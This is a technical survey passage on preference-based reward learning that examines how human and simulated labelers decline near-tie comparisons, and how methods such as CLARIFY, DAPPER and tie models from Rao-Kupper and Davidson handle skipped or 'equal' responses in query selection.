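Experiments with thousands of queries use programs as labelers, and the choice of program determines which kind of refusal a method must handle. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a widely used set of these programs, which base their answers on the true returns of the two segments being compared. The skip labeler discards a query if both returns fall below a threshold, and a separate labeler declares a tie if the returns differ by less than a threshold. Both thresholds are 10% of the agent's current average return over a segment of the same length, so they rise as the agent improves.

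*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a labeler that skips near-ties, declining when the returns of the two segments differ by less than 50% or 70% of the average segment return in the data. The paper calls this percentage the skip rate, but it sets the threshold, not the share of queries skipped. *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method by some of the same researchers, uses a labeler that never declines. It guesses at random when the full runs containing the two segments have nearly the same return.

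Suppose an average segment earns 10 points. The labelers then respond as follows.

| Returns of the two segments | *B-Pref*, skip labeler | *B-Pref*, tie labeler | *CLARIFY*, 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | Skips | Declares a tie | Skips |
| 12 and 12.5 | Chooses | Declares a tie | Skips |
| 9 and 12 | Chooses | Chooses | Skips |
| 4 and 12 | Chooses | Chooses | Chooses |

If rewards are never negative, two segments that both earn less than 1 point must also differ by less than 1. With the same average, the *CLARIFY* labeler therefore skips every pair that the *B-Pref* skip labeler does, plus many pairs of good segments. The difference matters most late in training, when a competent agent produces few pairs in which both segments are bad but may produce many near-ties. Results with one labeler are weak evidence about the other, and the two are easy to confuse. Even Lee and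 colleagues describe the skip labeler as skipping similar behaviours when they discuss their results.

*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) still uses both the skip rule and the tie rule in one simulated labeler, which also makes random errors and tends to focus on part of the clip.

### How often people decline near-ties

The clearest human evidence comes from *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025), which teaches a four-legged robot to walk. Five people each judged the same 105 queries in random order. Each query showed a reference video of the desired walk and two candidate videos. Participants chose the candidate closer to the reference or pressed "Can't decide", taking about seven seconds per query on average. The researchers told them to consider only the height and tilt of the robot's body.

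For each candidate, the researchers expressed the errors in height and tilt as fractions of their possible ranges, added them and divided the sum by the square root of 2. They then took the difference between the two candidates' results. If one robot matches the reference and the other is 16 cm too tall and tilted by 4 degrees, the difference is 0.42.

When the difference was small, people answered "Can't decide" about 60% of the time. That share fell as the difference grew, and nobody declined when it was above 0.4. People who did choose were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difference, and always right when it was above 0.3.

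Two videos can look very different even when the difference measured here is small. A level robot that stands 16 cm too tall is as far from the target as one that stands 16 cm too low, or one of the right height that tilts by 8 degrees. The test therefore mixes near-ties with pairs whose merits are incomparable. People also saw the right answer in the reference video, so labelers who have to consult their own preferences may find the same pairs harder.

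When people can't decline, they make more errors on near-ties. For *S-EPOA*, Mu and colleagues showed labelers pairs of 1.5-second clips of simulated robots, with 60 queries at each of several differences in return. As the difference shrank, the labelers picked the clip with the higher return less often. In a similar test for *CLARIFY*, the labelers could skip, and on all three tasks smaller differences led to more skips and more errors among the remaining answers. The labelers in both tests were the researchers themselves, who knew the tasks and the hypothesis.

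Near-ties therefore give the learner fewer answers, and those answers are less reliable. Bradley-Terry already accounts for the lower reliability, but the missing answers need a separate model.

### Why disagreement leads to near-ties

*S-EPOA* argues that disagreement, the spread of predicted preferences across an ensemble, favors near-ties. Suppose that every network's estimate of every segment's return has a random error of the same typical size, so that pairs differ only in the true gap between their two returns. The logistic curve is steepest at a gap of zero, so the same error shifts the predicted preference most on a near-tie. If the estimated gaps have a standard deviation of 1, the disagreement is about 0.043 for a true gap of 0 and 0.005 for a true gap of 3.

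The assumption of equal errors is strong. It fits best late in learning, when the networks' predictions are about equally accurate for most segments. Early on, the predictions may be far more uncertain for some pairs than for others.

*S-EPOA* counters the tendency by training the robot to perform a range of distinct skills, such as different gaits, and estimating the return of each one. It scores a query by

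$$\big(1 + \text{difference between the skills' estimated returns}\big)\times\big(1 + \text{disagreement}\big)$$

with both quantities rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This resembles the product rule, but is much gentler. A pair with no difference between the skills keeps half of its maximum score, whereas an answer probability of zero would remove the pair altogether. The effect on the queries varied by task. With the random-guessing labeler at a 30% threshold, the share of distinguishable queries rose from 24% to 46% for a running Walker and from 33% to 48% for a running cheetah, but only from 36% to 38% for a walking four-legged robot.

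Choosing more near-ties doesn't always worsen learning. On the same four-legged robot walking task, Lee and colleagues compared several ways of choosing 2,000 queries with their tie labeler. The uncertainty-based rules, including disagreement, drew more ties than the alternatives but still led to higher returns. Their labeler has a narrow threshold of 10% and records a tie as half a vote for each segment, so the learner still gets some information from the query. Choosing near-ties harms learning far more when the labeler skips everything within 50%.

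### CLARIFY: learning from skipped queries

CLARIFY works with a fixed collection of unlabeled segments. It uses skipped queries to learn which pairs people can tell apart, then looks for more such pairs.

1. The labeler responds to a random batch of queries.
2. A neural network, the encoder, turns each segment into a list of 16 numbers, which is its position in an abstract space.
3. The program measures the distance between the two segments of each candidate pair and favors distances at which the labeler has usually given an answer.
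4. Among the pairs that remain, it asks those with the most disagreement.
5. It updates the reward model and the encoder with the responses and returns to step 3.

Two training objectives shape the space. The ambiguity loss pushes the segments of an answered query apart and pulls those of a skipped query together:

$$L_{\text{amb}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{answered}}\big[d(z_0,z_1)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{skipped}}\big[d(z_0,z_1)\big]$$

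Here z₀ and z₁ are the positions of the two segments and d is the distance between them. By itself, this loss can overfit a small set of responses or collapse skipped pairs onto a single point, and it ignores which segment won. The quadrilateral loss therefore takes two answered queries at a time. It pulls the winners together and the losers together, and pushes each winner away from the other query's loser. Because it uses pairs of queries, n answers give about n² training examples.

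To choose queries, CLARIFY sorts the distances into bins and calculates c, the share of queries in each bin that people answered. It then weights each bin by the average of two quantities, 2c − 1 (or zero if that is negative) and c/(1 − c), after rescaling each to sum to one across the bins. Suppose there are three bins with equally many candidates, and people answer 20%, 50% and 80% of the queries in them. The combined weights are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.88, which would raise the share of answered queries from 50% in a uniform draw to 76%.

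The product rule would weight the three bins by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, favoring the clearest bin over the least clear by 4 to 1. CLARIFY favors it by 37 to 1, so it acts more like a rule that filters out doubtful pairs and then ranks the rest by disagreement.

Mu and colleagues compared the share of queries that the simulated labeler answered, using the 50% threshold.

| Task | CLARIFY | Plain reward model | Transformer reward model | Maximum disagreement |
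|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a dial | 76% | 47% | 44% | 32% |
| Hammering a nail | 63% | 50% | 49% | 13% |
| Sweeping an object into a target | 69% | 37% | 32% | 26% |
| Walking | 47% | 36% | 38% | 16% |

The labeler answered only 13% to 32% of the queries chosen for having the most disagreement, compared with 36% to 50% of those for the plain reward model. Mu and colleagues don't state how they chose queries for the plain model. If they chose them at random, as the plain model's similarity to the transformer model suggests, then disagreement was much worse than chance at finding pairs the labeler would judge.

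Maximum disagreement still trained better policies than the plain model on all nine tasks in the main comparison. On the sweeping task, its policies succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 23% for the plain model. The few answers it obtained may have been more useful. A high share of answers is therefore a poor goal by itself, which is why the learner multiplies the probability of an answer by the expected variance reduction.

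In an ablation where CLARIFY simply chose the pairs most likely to be clear, success fell from 78% to 61% on the dial task and from 68% to 49% on sweeping. On sweeping, this was worse than choosing pairs by disagreement alone. Mu and colleagues suggest that the clearest pairs were too similar to one another.

The full method had the best average result on all nine tasks with the 50% threshold and on eight of nine with the 70% threshold, over six runs each. Some margins were small, such as a return of 796 on walking against 789 for the best rival. The lead was large on closing a box, with 29% success against 8%, but the standard deviation was 16 points, and training on the true reward achieved 95%. Three tasks used better data than usual, because otherwise every method would have failed with a labeler that skips so much.

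CLARIFY seemed to need few queries. With 100, it succeeded on the dial task 60% of the time, while a baseline with 2,000 succeeded 59% of the time. The paper calls this baseline the plain reward model, but that label is probably wrong, because the baseline's average results with 1,000 queries match those of maximum disagreement in the main comparison.

The researchers again served as the labelers in a human test on the walking task, which compared CLARIFY with maximum disagreement over three runs each, with 100 responses per run. They gave a preference on 63% of CLARIFY's queries and 53% of those chosen by maximum disagreement. Their choices agreed with the true reward 87% of the time with CLARIFY and 67% with maximum disagreement, and the average returns were 421 and 266. The difference in answer rates is uncertain because each method had only three runs, with a spread of 6 to 9 points between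 runs, but the gap in accuracy is larger.

On the same task, the simulated labeler had answered 47% of CLARIFY's queries and only 16% of those chosen by disagreement. The people answered much more often. The 50% threshold therefore appears to exaggerate both the number of refusals and the advantage of avoiding them, at least for labelers who know the task well.

### DAPPER: producing behaviour that people can tell apart

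CLARIFY can only choose among the segments it has. If an agent's behaviour hardly changes between rounds, nearly every available pair may be a near-tie. To change the behaviour, DAPPER trains a new policy from scratch in each round and compares it with earlier ones in ten queries.

A second network, the discriminator, takes two runs of the robot and estimates the probability that people can state a preference. It learns from all earlier queries, including those answered "Can't decide", so its output is an answer probability. DAPPER uses it in two places. The new policy's training reward is 40% learned preference and 60% the discriminator's estimate that people could judge it against earlier policies. DAPPER then picks an earlier policy x for the comparison with probability proportional to

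$$e^{\alpha D_x}$$

where D_x is the discriminator's output for the pair and α controls how strongly clear pairs are favored.

The published setting is α = 0.001. Because D_x lies between 0 and 1, the exponential lies between 1 and 1.001, so the clearest possible pair (D_x = 1) is only 0.1% more likely to be picked than the least clear pair (D_x = 0). If the formula and setting are printed correctly, DAPPER picks almost uniformly at this step, and most of its advantage must come from how it trains policies. Kadokawa and colleagues found that a larger α raised the share of answered queries but slowed learning, because the robot kept asking about the easiest comparisons. This result agrees with the CLARIFY ablation.

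DAPPER was tested with a simulated labeler that declines when the difference is below 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, a range based on the human test. It needed the fewest queries at every threshold. At 0.4, a version without the discriminator's part of the reward needed more than three times as many, and the earlier methods failed to learn the target walk within 2,000 queries. The DAPPER paper estimates that the method needs about a tenth as many queries as previous approaches, which is still hundreds.

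Better prediction of refusals explains only part of DAPPER's advantage over the basic method. DAPPER still did better with a threshold of zero, where the labeler answers everything, because training from scratch produced more varied behaviour. DAPPER also failed at thresholds well above the human range. The discriminator can be unreliable in early rounds, when it has seen only a few dozen responses. The researchers reduced this problem by randomly switching off parts of the network and averaging the results, but they expect it to get worse with more features.

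Another experiment used the language model GPT-5 as the labeler and gave it three frames from each video. Such models rarely decline to choose, so its instructions were to run a statistical test and decline if it found no clear difference. It declined 24% of DAPPER's queries and 47% of the basic method's. When it did choose, it was right 85% of the time on DAPPER's queries and 62% of the time on the basic method's.

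### Estimating the answer probability from few responses

A new labeler may have given only twenty responses, too few to train a discriminator. The simplest way to estimate the probability of an answer is to count answers and refusals. A Beta distribution represents the uncertainty in this estimate using two parameters, which can be read as counts of answers and refusals. If the learner starts with prior counts of 4 answers and 1 refusal, then sees 12 answers and 8 refusals, the estimated answer probability is 16/25 = 64%, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

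This estimate helps with planning, since getting 100 labels would take about 156 queries. It can't improve the choice of query, because it multiplies every score by the same number. To choose better, the learner needs separate counts for different kinds of query, such as clips filmed at night or replies about law.

Near-ties don't form a fixed category, so they call for a model that uses the reward gap. The near-tie formula from *Indecision Modeling* provides one. If g is the reward gap, the odds of an answer are

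$$\frac{a}{1-a} = \frac{e^{g} + e^{-g}}{e^{\lambda}}$$

With λ = 2, the answer probability is 21% for a gap of 0, 50% for a gap of 2 and 88% for a gap of 4. For gaps above about 2, the logarithm of the odds is almost exactly |g| − λ. This is a logistic regression on the size of the gap, and it is easy to extend:

$$\log\frac{a}{1-a} = b_0 + b_1\,|w\cdot x| + b_2 t_2 + b_3 t_3 + \dots$$

The other inputs, t₂, t₃ and so on, are traits that reflect the remaining reasons to decline. They might include the estimated reward of the better segment, the total evidence on both sides, the length of the clips, the topic, and the time since the labeler's last break. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward, so the learner has to measure "both bad" against the average of some reference set.

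The learner should calculate the answer probability for each posterior sample and then average the probabilities. If it used the gap at the mean weights instead, it would treat query Q in the running example as a near-tie, because Q's gap is either 3 or −3 and its mean is zero. With b₀ = −1, b₁ = 1 and no other traits, a gap of zero gives an answer probability of 27%, while averaging over the samples gives 88%. For P, whose gap is 2 or −2, the mean gap also gives 27%, and averaging over the samples gives 73%.

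A small number of responses can support only a few coefficients. McElfresh and colleagues fitted a near-tie model with three weights and a threshold to 20 responses from each person, and it predicted the other 20 about as well as it fitted the first. Their neural network had a median log-likelihood of −0.04 per response on the data it was trained on, where 0 would be perfect, but −1.15 on new responses, slightly worse than the −1.10 of a baseline that ignored the patients. A sensible start is b₀ and b₁ alone, with a prior that keeps each added coefficient near zero until the responses support it.

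People also differ in how readily they decline. In the kidney survey, 26 of the 132 participants never declined, and no single explanation fitted the rest. Each labeler therefore needs a separate model, but it can start from the group's average. Suppose the group answers 80% of queries, and the learner gives this average the weight of ten responses. If a new labeler answers only one of the first five queries, the estimate falls to 9/15 = 60%. If the labeler has answered 10 out of 50, it falls to 18/60 = 30%. The same approach works for the coefficients of the logistic model.

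If the model wrongly predicts that a labeler will decline certain questions, such as legal ones, the learner stops selecting them and never collects the answers that would correct the prediction. Drawing a small share of queries at random, perhaps one in ten, prevents this.

Those random queries also allow a fair calibration check. If the model is calibrated, people will answer about 70% of the queries it gives a 70% chance of being answered. The learner records each prediction before the response arrives, then compares the predictions with what people did. Here is an invented example with 60 queries.

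| Predicted answer probability | Queries | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 9 (45%) |
| 60% | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| 90% | 20 | 15 (75%) |

The model ranks the groups correctly, but its predictions are too extreme. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of an answer and the outcome (1 for an answer, 0 for a refusal), is 0.24. Predicting 60% for every query would give the same score. Moving the predictions closer together, to 45%, 60% and 75%, would lower it to 0.225. However, with 20 queries per group, the standard error is 7 to 11 percentage points, so this check can detect only large errors.

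If every answer probability is too high by the same factor, the product rule still picks the same query. Errors that differ between queries do more harm, because the learner favors high scores and so tends to select queries whose answer probability it has overestimated. A model can be calibrated on random queries and still overestimate answer probabilities for the queries the learner asks, so calibration needs to be checked separately on each group.

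## What does a refusal reveal about the reward?

People often decline near-ties, so a refusal can be evidence that the reward gap is small. The product rule does not use that evidence. To use it, the learner has to update its posterior after a refusal, as it does after an answer of A or B.

Let m be the current mean of the weights and μ_y the mean after response y. By the same argument as before, the expected variance reduction is

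$$\sum_{y \in \{A,\,B,\,\varnothing\}} P(y)\,|\mu_y - m|^2$$

The sampling program has to compute one more weighted average for each pair. It also needs a formula for the chance of a refusal under each sampled reward model, and most of the difficulty is in specifying that formula.

### Where the extra value comes from

Suppose the reward depends on one feature, whose weight T is −2, 0 or +2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the variance of T is 2. Segment A scores 1 higher than segment B on that feature, so the reward gap is T. The labeler never makes a mistake and declines exactly when T is 0. An answer of A then means that T is +2, an answer of B means that it is −2, and a refusal means that it is 0. Every response reveals T exactly, so the query removes all of the variance.

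A learner that uses the product rule, and models the choice at 0 as a coin flip, gives the same query a score of 0.5. It calculates that an answer would move the mean to +1 or −1 and reduce the variance by 1, then halves that reduction because the labeler answers half the time. If the labeler declines, this learner discards the response, so its variance stays at 2 when it should fall to 0.

The score splits into two parts. Let C be 1 if the labeler states a preference and 0 if they decline, and let a be the answer probability. The law of total variance gives

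$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[T \mid C]\big)}_{\text{response part}} + \underbrace{a\,\Big(\operatorname{Var}(T \mid C{=}1) - \mathbb{E}_Y\big[\operatorname{Var}(T \mid C{=}1, Y)\big]\Big)}_{\text{choice part}}$$

The response part is the expected variance reduction from knowing only whether the person answered. The choice part is the further reduction from knowing which segment they picked. If refusals are independent of the reward, the response part is zero and the choice part equals the value given by the product rule.

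In the example, the response part is also zero, even though a refusal is very informative, because the mean of T is 0 whether or not the labeler answers. A refusal lowers the variance from 2 to 0. Learning only that the labeler answered raises it to 4, because only −2 and +2 remain. The choice then removes all 4, and since the labeler answers half the time, the expected reduction is 2. The product rule is wrong here because it uses the variance over all cases instead of the larger variance among answered cases.

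Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, derive a similar split for classifiers. Their score adds the value of a label, weighted by the probability r of getting it, to the value of seeing whether the labeler responds. The response term contains the factor r(1 − r), so it vanishes when the labeler is nearly certain to answer or to decline. When people decline uncertain items, a refusal on an item exactly on the boundary between two classes also reveals little about where the boundary lies, because uncertainty peaks at the boundary and a small shift in either direction hardly changes the chance of a refusal.

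Including the response term when choosing queries had a small measured benefit. In simulations with a labeler who answered 40% of items on average, Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan compared their full score with a version that chose queries without the term but still learned from refusals. After 900 queries, including the term cut avoidable error by 23% in one setting, or about 0.01 percentage points of classification error. In the five other settings where refusals were informative, the difference was within the noise.

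They also replayed the refusals of ten people who had sorted 2,999 consumer complaints by product. These annotators answered 97% of the complaints that a classifier found clearest and 83% of those it found most uncertain. After 600 queries beyond the initial sample, the test error was 23.1% with the full method and 23.2% with a score that only discounted for refusals. After 150 queries, both did worse than asking about the most uncertain complaints. The three-valued example therefore exaggerates the benefit to expect, since real people don't decline with perfect regularity.

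### The "About Equal" option

To learn from a refusal, the learner needs a formula that links it to the reward gap. Bıyık and colleagues gave labelers an "About Equal" button and modeled it with a parameter δ, the smallest difference a person can perceive. If g is the reward gap, the three probabilities are

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\delta - g}}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\delta + g}}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = \big(e^{2\delta}-1\big)\,P(A)\,P(B)$$

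With δ = 0, nobody presses the "equal" button and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. With δ = 1, the chance of an "equal" response is 46% when the reward gap is 0 and 10% when it is 3.

Under this model, the response part has value when the posterior is lopsided. Suppose the gap is either 0 or 3, with equal probability, and δ = 1. An "equal" response raises the probability of 0 from 50% to 82%. The response part is 0.36 and the choice part is 0.51, for a total of 0.87, while the product rule with Bradley-Terry choices gives only 0.42. For query P in the running example, however, an "equal" response reveals nothing, because the gap is 2 or −2 and people are equally likely to press the button in either case. A near-tie refusal is informative only if the plausible reward models disagree about the size of the gap.

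Bıyık and colleagues tested the button with 100 simulated users. Learning from "equal" responses instead of throwing them away helped in three of four environments and made little difference in the fourth. In another test, each user had a different δ between 0 and 2, and the learner had to estimate δ along with the reward. It did worse than a learner that knew δ, but better than one whose users always had to choose. The simulated users followed the same formula that the learner assumed, so these tests don't show how well the formula fits people.

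### Two older models of ties

The "About Equal" formula is a tie model that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, with their parameter ν written as e^δ. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set it beside a rival that Davidson proposed in 1970. Rao and Kupper reasoned that judges declare a tie when a difference falls below their threshold of perception. Davidson started from a rule about choice, that the odds of A over B should depend only on the strengths of A and B, and made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

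$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu_D}{e^{g/2} + e^{-g/2} + 2\nu_D}$$

McElfresh and colleagues fitted a near-tie model of the same form, but with the gap doubled, to choices between kidney patients. The two tie models differ at large gaps, even when they agree at a gap of zero.

| Reward gap | Ties, Rao and Kupper (δ = 1) | Ties, Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 46% |
| 1 | 38% | 43% |
| 3 | 10% | 27% |
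| 6 | 0.6% | 8% |

They also imply different errors for a learner that fits plain Bradley-Terry. Such a learner can drop the ties, or it can count each one as half a vote for each segment, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. With unlimited data and the settings in the table above, it would arrive at these estimates:

| True gap and treatment of ties | Rao and Kupper labeler | Davidson labeler |
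|---|---|---|
| Gap of 1, ties dropped | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| Gap of 1, half votes | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Gap of 3, ties dropped | 3.89 | 3.00 |
| Gap of 3, half votes | 2.61 | 1.60 |

Dropping ties wastes information but does no other harm if Davidson's model is right, whereas under Rao and Kupper's model it also exaggerates the reward gaps, because labelers who do choose pick the higher-reward option more often than Bradley-Terry predicts. Counting each tie as half a vote for each option shrinks the gaps under both models.

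Forcing people to choose has the same effect as half votes if they break ties at random. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) prove this for the Rao and Kupper model in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*. The shrinkage can't exceed log((1 + ν²)/2ν), which is 0.43 for δ = 1, but many gaps in real data are small enough for that to matter. In one pair from a dataset of chatbot replies, both replies are clarifying questions about a running routine, and the average gap between their reward model scores is 0.003. Language models trained with the tie model did better than those trained without it, though other language models, not people, labeled the ties.

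### Ties in reward models for language models

Chen and colleagues added both tie models to direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They cite Rao and Kupper's complaint that a model without ties wastes some of what people convey when they state no preference. In translation and summarization, the standard method did worse when closely matched pairs were added to its training data with one reply marked as the winner. With either tie model, the same pairs could be added as ties without that loss. An automatic score or a trained model picked the close pairs, so the test didn't involve human indecision.

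*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats comparisons as points on a scale from "significantly better" through "approximately equal" to "significantly worse". Its reward model learns the thresholds between these levels from the data. If the scale has three levels and symmetric thresholds, this is the Rao and Kupper model, with δ as the threshold. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses a tie model to train a reward model for generated video, because plain Bradley-Terry often produced sizeable reward gaps between tied videos. It sets the tie parameter to 5, which in Rao and Kupper's formula means that two equally good videos tie 67% of the time.

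The strongest evidence against treating a tie as a sign that two options are equally good comes from websites where people vote on replies from two anonymous language models. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three collections of these votes, in which 30% to 40% were draws. Rating systems borrowed from chess move the two models' ratings closer together after a draw. Skipping this update improved predictions of later votes, including draws, by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms, depending on the system. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, but their frequency depended almost not at all on how close the two models' ratings were.

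This is a problem for ranking chatbots, but less so for a reward model that scores individual replies. Two chatbots of very different ability can both name the capital of France correctly, so a draw on that question is good evidence that the replies are equally good but poor evidence that the chatbots are equally capable.

### "Equal", "incomparable" and "not now"

A tie model suits a labeler who declines because they see no difference between the options. Other reasons for declining depend on the reward differently, or not at all, so each needs its own likelihood.

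| Reason | When people are likely to give it | What the learner can infer |
|---|---|---|
| "Equal" | The reward gap is small | The size of the gap |
| "Both bad" | The better segment has a low reward | An upper limit on both rewards |
| "Incomparable" | The gap is small and there are strong points on both sides | Roughly how the opposing merits balance |
| "Not now" | At any time, whatever the pair | Nothing about the reward |

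Interfaces often record different reasons for refusing as the same response. On Afsharrad and colleagues' scale, zero can mean that the replies seem about equal or that the annotator is unsure. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gave annotators a separate "Tie" button, but its "Both bad / cannot judge" button still combines a judgment that both replies are bad with an inability to judge them. Lee and colleagues call two poor segments incomparable and discard the query, which loses the information that both were poor. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) avoids some of these problems by training on a graph in which arrows link better and worse replies. Its experiments allow for both tied and incomparable replies, so a missing arrow doesn't necessarily mean that two replies are equal.

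Treating "not now" as "equal" can lead the learner to the wrong weight. Suppose a labeler's true weight is +2, the gap equals the weight, and δ = 1. The labeler is interrupted on half the queries and presses "skip" each time. Counting genuine ties, 61% of responses are then skips. If the learner treats every skip as "equal", each one favors a weight of 0 over +2 by about 2 to 1. Of the remaining responses, 94% favor segment A, but there are too few of them to outweigh the skips. Whenever skips exceed 53% of responses, more data pushes the learner further toward the wrong weight, and in this example it would usually be confident after 200 queries that the weight is 0.

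Treating a genuine "equal" as "not now" is usually less harmful than the reverse, since the learner mainly loses information. If a single "skip" button has to cover every reason for declining, discarding skips is the safer default.

A similar mistake arises when a program treats silence as disapproval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would add a heart to a reply. Users rarely add one when the chatbot turns down a request, even if it was right to refuse, so the reward model sometimes penalized appropriate replies. Filtering the training data helped only slightly, and the developers relied on a separate safety reward to offset the bias.

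Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, offer a more flexible formula. They ask a language model to compare two items, such as cover letters, and to name the features on which they differ. If it doesn't mention a feature, it hasn't declared a tie, but the difference probably wasn't striking. Their model has one equation for whether a feature comes up and another for which item wins on it. With Δ as the difference between the items' scores on a feature, the odds of a mention are

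$$e^{\gamma}\,\big(e^{\Delta} + e^{-\Delta}\big)$$

Here γ is the general tendency to mention that feature, regardless of the difference. A similar term could represent a labeler's general willingness to answer, so that frequent skipping isn't mistaken for finding all the options equal.

### What a learner misses if only clear pairs get labels

Refusals also change which pairs end up in the training data. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a reward model for answers to legal questions. An automatic rule compared 3,600 pairs of answers, and the 1,220 that didn't tie were kept. When the supplied documents didn't contain the answer, the rule checked only whether each reply declined to answer, and preferred those that did. Two attempted answers therefore tied and were discarded, even if one was far more misleading. The product rule can produce a similar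 gap, because it lowers the score of any pair that people are likely to decline to compare.

Close pairs often reveal trade-offs, because a labeler who is indifferent between two clips has shown how much of one merit they would trade for another. Suppose, as in the Walker example, that a labeler's weights on distance and height are either (3, 1) or (1, 3). Clip A leads by 1 on distance and clip B leads by 3 on height. The gap is 0 under the first set of weights and −8 under the second. With δ = 1, the chance of "equal" is 46% under the first set and 0.08% under the second, so a single "equal" response favors the weights (3, 1) by almost 600 to 1.

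Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, found that labeling pairs with small predicted gaps generally produced better language models than labeling random pairs or pairs with large gaps. This seems to conflict with the harm Chen and colleagues saw from adding close pairs to the standard method, but a small predicted gap can just mean that the model doesn't yet know which reply is better. In Chen and colleagues' translation tests, the two translations in a close pair had almost equal scores on a quality measure, so marking one as the winner added mostly noise.

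*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses work showing that two-way labels can hide disagreement between groups, which is one argument for allowing a third response. If half of all labelers have a gap of +3 on a pair and the other half have −3, their pooled votes split evenly, just as they would on a pair that everyone finds equal. With an "equal" button and δ = 1, about 10% would press it on the contested pair and 46% on the true tie, but a learner that records only the winners can't distinguish the two cases.

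Leaving out unclear pairs isn't always harmful. When Lee and colleagues trained a four-legged robot, labelers who skipped poor pairs or declared ties were more useful than one who always picked the better segment. The harm depends on whether the task requires the distinctions that people decline to make.

### Can the learner recover what refusals hide?

Asking some queries at random ensures that every kind of pair can still be asked about, but it yields few labels for near-ties. If 50 of 500 queries are random, a fifth of those are near-ties, and people decline 60% of near-ties, the learner gets only four answers about them. The random queries are more useful for understanding refusals, because they vary in uncertainty. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan show that if every query has the same uncertainty, no amount of data can separate a labeler's general reluctance to answer from the effect of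 uncertainty.

Asking a second labeler helps when the first declined for lack of time or expertise. Among the ten people who sorted complaints, answer rates ranged from about 75% to 97%, so many items that one person skipped would have received a label from another. Nguyen and colleagues suggest learning each person's area of expertise, asking them mainly about that, and pooling the labels. When two options are nearly tied, a second person is likely to decline as well, and any choice they do make reflects their own preference, which may differ from the first labeler's.

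An AI judge nearly always answers, which can be a drawback. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) compared human votes with GPT-4.1's verdicts. GPT-4.1 agreed with people on clear winners more often than a method that scored replies by the facts they contained. But it declared ties on only 4.25% of single-turn prompts, and it reversed the human preference 1,102 times, compared with 817 for the fact-based method. Filling in skipped pairs with such a judge would turn many ties into false preferences. Newer models may do better, but a learner should first check how often its judge declares a tie when people do.

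Longer segments can turn a near-tie into a clear choice. Suppose one robot earns 0.5 more reward per second than another, the learner doesn't know which, and the labeler watches both clips once. With δ = 1, the Rao and Kupper model gives:

| Length of each clip | Gap | "Equal" responses | Uncertainty removed per query | Removed per second watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 1 | 38% | 23% | 5.9% |
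| 4 seconds | 2 | 22% | 60% | 7.5% |
| 6 seconds | 3 | 10% | 83% | 6.9% |

Here the four-second clips make the best use of the labeler's time. The longest clips get the most answers, but they take too long to watch. Longer clips also make it harder to tell which moment earned the reward, and they don't help if the two robots really are equally good.

The learner can also allow for several reasons at once. If a labeler skips a share π of queries for reasons unrelated to the reward, the chance of a response without a preference is

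$$\pi + (1-\pi)\,P(\text{equal} \mid w)$$

For the interrupted labeler, π is 0.5, so each skip favors a weight of 0 by only 1.2:1 instead of 2:1. The answers outweigh the skips, so the learner reaches the right conclusion. The correction also weakens the evidence from one "equal" response in the Walker result, from almost 600:1 to about 10:1 if just 5% of responses are unrelated skips.

This mixture works only if the learner can estimate π. Clear pairs help. At a gap of 6, the Rao and Kupper model predicts "equal" only 0.6% of the time, so almost every skip there must have another cause. Davidson's model predicts 8% at the same gap, so the estimate depends on the choice of tie model. Giving labelers separate buttons for "equal", "both bad", "can't compare" and "not now" is simpler, although tired labelers may still press the nearest one.

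## How is each response folded in before the next comparison?

In the running example, the product rule picks query Q first because Q scores 0.74 and P scores 0.70. Suppose the labeler picks clip A. Updating with Bayes' rule raises the probability that weight 2 is +1 from 50% to 95% and lowers the variance of weight 2 from 1 to 0.18. Weight 1 has no effect on Q, so its variance stays at 4.

The learner now scores the candidates again. A new pair with the same feature difference as Q would reduce the variance by only 0.08, or 0.07 after the discount for refusals. The pair has to be new because a person who sees the same two clips a minute later will probably repeat their answer. P still scores 0.70, so the learner asks it next.

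Suppose the labeler declines P for a reason unrelated to the reward. The distribution over the weights doesn't change, but the estimated answer probability falls. If the learner's belief about that probability was Beta(3, 7), with a mean of 0.30, the refusal changes it to Beta(3, 8), with a mean of 0.27. P's score falls to 0.63, which is still the highest, so the learner shows another pair like P. This time the labeler picks A.

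| Event | Variance of weight 1 | Variance of weight 2 | Answer probability for P | Score of P | Score of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Labeler answers Q | 4 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Labeler declines P | 4 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Labeler answers P | 1.68 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

The Beta count adjusts slowly. If the labeler could never judge pairs like P, the learner would rank Q above P only after 86 refusals in a row. A penalty for each question prevents this.

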